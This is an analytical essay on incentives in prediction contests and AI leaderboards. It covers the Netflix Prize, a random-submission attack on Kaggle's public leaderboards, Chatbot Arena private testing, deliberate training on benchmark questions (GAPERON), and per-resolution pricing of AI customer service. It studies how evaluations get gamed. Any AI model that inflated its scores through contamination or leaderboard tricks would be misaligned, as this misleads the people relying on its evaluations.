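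Netflix got a great deal of work for its money. It paid $1.1 million in total, including two Progress Prizes, and Netflix (2009) announced that more than 40,000 teams took part, or less than $30 per team. Even the winners of the first Progress Prize earned at most $25 an hour from it, since they reported over 2,000 hours of work. Many contestants must have cared about the problem or their reputations as well as the money, and a hospital that wanted a triage classifier could not count on the same enthusiasm.

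Netflix used only part of what it bought, and Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* quotes the company's explanation from a blog post. The first Progress Prize went to a combination of 107 algorithms, and Netflix took the best two. The table compares the errors of those two algorithms on the quiz set with those of the full systems.

| System | Error | Improvement on Cinematch |
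|---|---|---|
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | |
| Best single algorithm of the 107 | 0.8914 | 6.3% |
| Best two combined | 0.88 | 7.5% |
| All 107, after one year | 0.871 | 8.4% |
| Final winner, after almost three years | 0.8554 | 10.1% |

Two algorithms provided about three quarters of the final improvement. They could handle 100 million ratings, so Netflix had to adapt them to work with its more than 5 billion and to include new ratings as customers added them. It also tested some of the later methods, but decided the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

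The score left out the cost of running the system, so contestants had no reason to keep their systems simple. The business also changed during the contest, as customers began to stream films instead of waiting for DVDs. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, report that Netflix still used algorithms from the contest to predict ratings, but had learned much better ways to help people find something to watch than focusing on films with high predicted ratings. Both problems are forms of distortion, so a larger test set would not have solved them. A limit on computing time might have helped with the first.

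The two algorithms came from the $50,000 prize, but the $1 million prize may have attracted the teams that developed them, so it was not necessarily wasted. No one knows how much Netflix's own engineers could have improved Cinematch with $1.1 million. The 10% target was well chosen, since Feuerverger and colleagues think it was close to the best anyone could achieve with these data. With a target of 12%, Netflix might have received the same two algorithms without paying the main prize, but contestants might also have given up sooner.

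Releasing the data also created a privacy risk. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest, fearing legal trouble, after researchers showed that it might be possible to identify some customers from their supposedly anonymous ratings. The risk would be more serious for a hospital releasing patient records.

### Kaggle and its hidden test sets

Kaggle runs contests where companies offer prizes for the best predictions on their data. Like Netflix, it shows contestants a public score during the contest and decides the prizes on a separate private set. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in more than a hundred of these contests. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, though they had expected repeated use of the public set to inflate its scores. The clearest exceptions were contests with small test sets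 or whose public and private data differed in kind.

A contestant can inflate a public leaderboard score without building a model. Suppose the public set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The contestant submits 200 sheets of random answers, flips every answer on each sheet that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote among all 200 sheets on each question. After the flips, each sheet is right slightly more often than chance on the public set, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined sheet will score about 64% on the public set but still only 50% on the private one.

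*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that resists this attack. It shows a new score only if an entry beats the contestant's previous best by more than a set step, and it rounds the score to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of five percentage points, fewer than one random sheet in 1,000 would score above 55%, so a contestant would probably learn nothing from the 200 sheets.

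Blum and Hardt prove that with *k* entries and *n* test cases, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of

(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3).

The error therefore grows very slowly with the number of entries, whereas the attack on an ordinary leaderboard produces an error proportional to √(*k*/*n*). But honest contestants get no feedback on small improvements. Late in the Netflix contest, when teams were separated by 0.0001, a step large enough to exceed the noise would have hidden nearly all their progress.

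Kaggle's contestants probably overfitted so little because the prize depended on the private score, which left them no reason to inflate the public one. Doing so would only have made the public score a worse guide to their private score. A developer that can publish its best public score does have a reason to inflate it, so Kaggle's record does not show that leaderboards in general resist overfitting.

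Comparing public and private scores also can't detect a contestant who has the answers for both test sets. In 2019, the Malaysian pet-adoption website PetFinder.my ran a contest to predict how quickly pets would find homes. The winning team had collected the answers for the test pets and disguised them in an additional data set that its program used. The program looked up the answer for only about one pet in ten, which gave the team an excellent score without making it look suspicious.

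Benjamin Minixhofer, another contestant, discovered the cheat months later while examining the winning code for possible use on the website. Kaggle then disqualified the team, which had won $10,000. Keeping the test answers secret had not prevented the fraud because the answers could be found outside the contest. A hospital that received only a classifier's predictions could not inspect its code. If the test used old cases, the firm might also be able to find out what had happened to some of the patients.

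### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena pays its participants nothing, but a high rank brings publicity and perhaps customers. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models. About 70% of the OpenRouter traffic that researchers could match to the Arena's ranking goes to models within 150 points of the leader. But good models would attract customers without a leaderboard, so this figure doesn't measure how much a higher rank is worth.

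*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how developers compete there. It combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025, and found that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard, another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that interpret images, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. It found none from academic laboratories.

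To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The test of identical copies shows that luck can move a model several places. Submitting a second identical copy raises the best score by about 6 points on average, less than the 17-point gap in that test. This estimate applies the earlier arithmetic on picking the best of several scores, with a margin of error of about 20 points on each score. In the test of different versions, the difference in scores could reflect quality as well as luck. If the better-scoring version really was better, choosing it also helped its later users.

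The paper's simulation is less convincing. In one passage, testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but in another, testing 20 raises it by only about 50. The simulated versions also differ in true quality, so luck explains only part of the gain.

### Unequal access to the Arena's data

Private testing also gives a developer more of the questions that people ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them, partly because the site showed some developers' models much more often. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while a model from the start-up Reka appeared in at most 3.3%. A developer that runs its own model also sees every question sent to it, but one whose model runs on another company's servers could request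 only 20% of the data.

These questions are useful because people often ask the same things. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with different shares of Arena data. An AI judge, in place of human voters, then compared their answers to 500 Arena questions with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

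| Share of training data from the Arena | Comparisons won on Arena questions | Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain is specific to the Arena, because the exam scores did not rise. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Practice at answering real people's questions may make a model better at that task without improving its exam scores. A fairer check would use questions from people who had never visited the Arena.

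The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's votes all come from its active period, but the questions keep changing. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from about 24% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian would therefore rank too low if the site retired it before Russian questions became common. In a simulation with four models and a similar change in the questions, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

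### The operator's reply and the changes that followed

Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the Arena. They disclose in the paper that they began the study after noticing that the site seldom showed one of Cohere's models. As a competitor, Cohere has a reason to find fault, but it also has records that an outsider could not have obtained.

The Arena's operator, LMArena, disputed several of the paper's figures. It also rejected the claim of unfair treatment, arguing that any developer could submit models for testing and that one that chose to submit fewer was not being treated unfairly. It opposed the proposal to publish every private score, saying that the public could not try unreleased models for itself. But it accepted some of the criticism of how often it showed each model and said it would design a new sampling method.

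The absence of academic laboratories suggests that some developers didn't know they could test privately, which would weaken the first argument. The second argument doesn't address the complaint about selection. The site could publish how many versions a developer had tested without revealing their scores, which would let readers discount the best score. Votes collected after release gradually correct a lucky score, but by then the developer may already have had the publicity.

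In April 2025, Meta announced a high LMArena rank for Llama 4 Maverick, but the ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The version Meta released was different and later ranked far lower. LMArena said that Meta had not met its expectations and updated its policies to prevent similar confusion. A hospital could face the same problem if it tested one classifier and received another, so it should test the copy it will use.

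### How developers divide their investment

A leaderboard can also affect which abilities developers try to improve. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers that divide their investment among abilities such as coding, mathematics and writing. Each developer wants to win as many comparisons as possible for its money. Its benefit from competing with a given rival is

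Σ *w*ₖ*σ*(own ability in *k* − rival's ability in *k*),

where *w*ₖ is the weight of category *k* and *σ* turns a difference in ability into a probability of winning.

Developers can all end up with the same mix of strengths if they are equally good at turning money into each ability, but they can specialise if their talents differ enough. In one of the paper's examples, each of two developers gets four times as much from investing in its stronger ability as from investing in the other, so each puts all its money into the stronger one.

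Competition doesn't automatically lead developers to work on their weaknesses. On the Arena's scale, gaining 10 points raises a developer's chance of beating an equally good rival by about 1.4 percentage points, but its chance of beating a rival 400 points ahead by only about 0.5 percentage points. Each point therefore improves a developer's chances less when it is far behind. Raman and colleagues prove that such a developer will still catch up if it can gain points with few enough resources and some other assumptions hold. It might also catch up when these conditions don't hold.

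The Arena's records from March 2024 to September 2026 suggest that developers catch up in categories where they trail. For each new release, Raman and colleagues compared the developer's improvement in each of eight categories with its previous gap to the best rival. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Noise could produce some of this pattern, because unlucky low scores tend to be followed by higher ones, but Raman and colleagues found that it did not explain all of it.

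Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model also shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. But developers kept some distinct strengths. Cohere's models, for example, did better in creative writing than their overall level would predict.

These results are consistent with developers investing in whatever the Arena measures, but Raman and colleagues do not claim that the Arena caused the pattern. Developers also copy one another's methods and respond to customers, which could make their models more similar in quality, and there is no AI industry without leaderboards to use as a comparison. The ratings also don't show whether a model has become better at coding or better at pleasing people who ask the Arena about code.

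### A contest in which everyone trains on the test

The same competition gives developers a reason to be careless about test questions in their training data, which researchers call contamination. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, describe this as a game between developers. Each chooses a level of contamination *c* between 0 and 1 and receives

*m*(*c* − average of the others) − *αc* − *βp*(*c*) − *γ*.

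The first term is the benefit of scoring higher than the others. The second is the harm to the model's general quality. In the third, *p*(*c*) is the chance of getting caught and *β* is the penalty. The last is a fixed cost that a developer avoids by choosing *c* = 0.

The others' average lowers a developer's payoff by the same amount whatever it does, so it has no effect on the best choice. If *m* is less than *α*, nobody contaminates. Otherwise, the best positive level is where the extra risk of getting caught just cancels the extra gain,

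*βp*′(*c*) = *m* − *α*,

and a developer chooses it if the total gain exceeds the fixed cost.

Suppose *m* is 1, *α* is 0.4, *β* is 1, *γ* is 0.06 and *p*(*c*) is *c*². The best positive level is then 0.3, which improves a developer's payoff by 0.03 compared with staying clean, so every developer chooses it. Their scores rise equally, so nobody gains an advantage, and each ends up 0.27 worse off than if all had stayed clean. Doubling the penalty would lower the best positive level to 0.15, where the gain no longer covers the fixed cost, so everyone would stop.

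Godey and colleagues decided not to remove test questions from the training data of their French-English models, partly because the developers of the models they would compare them with might not have done so either. They also deliberately trained extra versions on test questions to see the effect. The largest model's MMLU score rose from 52% to 80%, about the same as Mistral Small, a much stronger model.

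The deliberate cheating worked less well in a smaller model, which needed test questions to make up 16% of its final training data to match a good rival. Its writing also became somewhat less coherent and original, according to an AI judge. But its scores did not fall on four benchmarks it had not trained on, and its score on one of them, a set of healthcare questions, rose from 39% to 56%. A buyer who checked for cheating with a different benchmark might therefore have found nothing wrong.

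Contamination can also happen unintentionally. Godey and colleagues found 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, compared with 1% for its predecessor. One likely reason is the program that selected high-quality web pages for the newer model. In a test, it ranked all the MMLU questions among the best 5% of documents. Keeping only that 5% would make any test questions on the web about 20 times as common in the training data.

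It is much harder to say how much contamination raised scores. Most models did better on the questions found in OLMo 2's data than on the others, but the questions found there may be easier. Outsiders can't make this comparison for developers that keep their training data secret. The game explains why developers might tolerate contamination, but its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real penalties or the chance of getting caught.

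### Customer service at a price per resolved case

Vendors of AI customer service offer the closest existing match to a linear contract. Their software answers a company's customers, and the company pays for each case the software resolves. Unlike payment per token, this doesn't reward long answers, but the two sides have to agree on what counts as resolved. The table gives the terms of three vendors as of 2025.

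| Vendor | Price per resolved case | What counts as resolved | A customer who simply leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | $0.99 | The customer confirms that the answer helped, or asks for no more help | Counts |
| Zendesk | About $1.50 to $2.00 | No human steps in, 72 hours pass without activity, and an AI model judges the case resolved | Counts if the AI model approves |
| Sierra | Negotiated | An outcome agreed with each client | Depends on the contract |

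Distortion is a much bigger problem here than noise, which largely averages out for a company with thousands of cases a month. A customer who leaves without asking for more help may be satisfied or may have given up, and the company pays either way. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, the software solves 500, 200 customers give up, and 300 ask for a human. At $0.99 for each customer who doesn't ask for more help, the company pays $693, or about $1.39 per problem solved.

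The vendor would earn another $99 if 100 of the customers who asked for a human gave up instead. It could bring this about by making it harder to find how to ask for one, which costs far less than solving 100 more problems. Zendesk's check should catch some of these cases, but the vendor supplies both the check and the service. The incentive doesn't prove that any vendor behaves this way, since vendors also have reputations to protect and a client that hears complaints can leave.

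Under a flat price, the vendor also earns as much for resetting a password as for settling a complicated billing dispute, so it will concentrate on the cases that are cheapest to resolve. Some of these cases could have been resolved without AI. If an ordinary help page would have solved 300 of the 500 problems, the company is paying $693 for 200 additional solutions, or about $3.47 each. This is the free-baseline problem of linear contracts, which a company could reduce by paying only for resolutions above its old system's rate.

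The price may be too low to make the vendor use the best model. Suppose a better model costs the vendor 5 cents more per case, and each case that goes to a human costs the company $6. If the better model resolves one more case in a hundred, the company saves 6 cents per case, so the two sides together gain. But the vendor would earn only about 1 cent more per case, so it will not switch unless the better model resolves at least five more cases in a hundred.

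A client can check the count by contacting a random sample of the customers whose cases the vendor billed. In the example, 29% of the billed cases were not solved. A sample of 100 would estimate that share with a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal the problem. The client could also pay only for sampled cases that the customer confirms were solved, at a proportionally higher price. The vendor would then earn nothing when customers give up.

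Many customers will not reply, and those who do may be unusually pleased or angry. Counting how many people contact the company again about the same problem within a week doesn't require replies, but it misses customers who took their business elsewhere.
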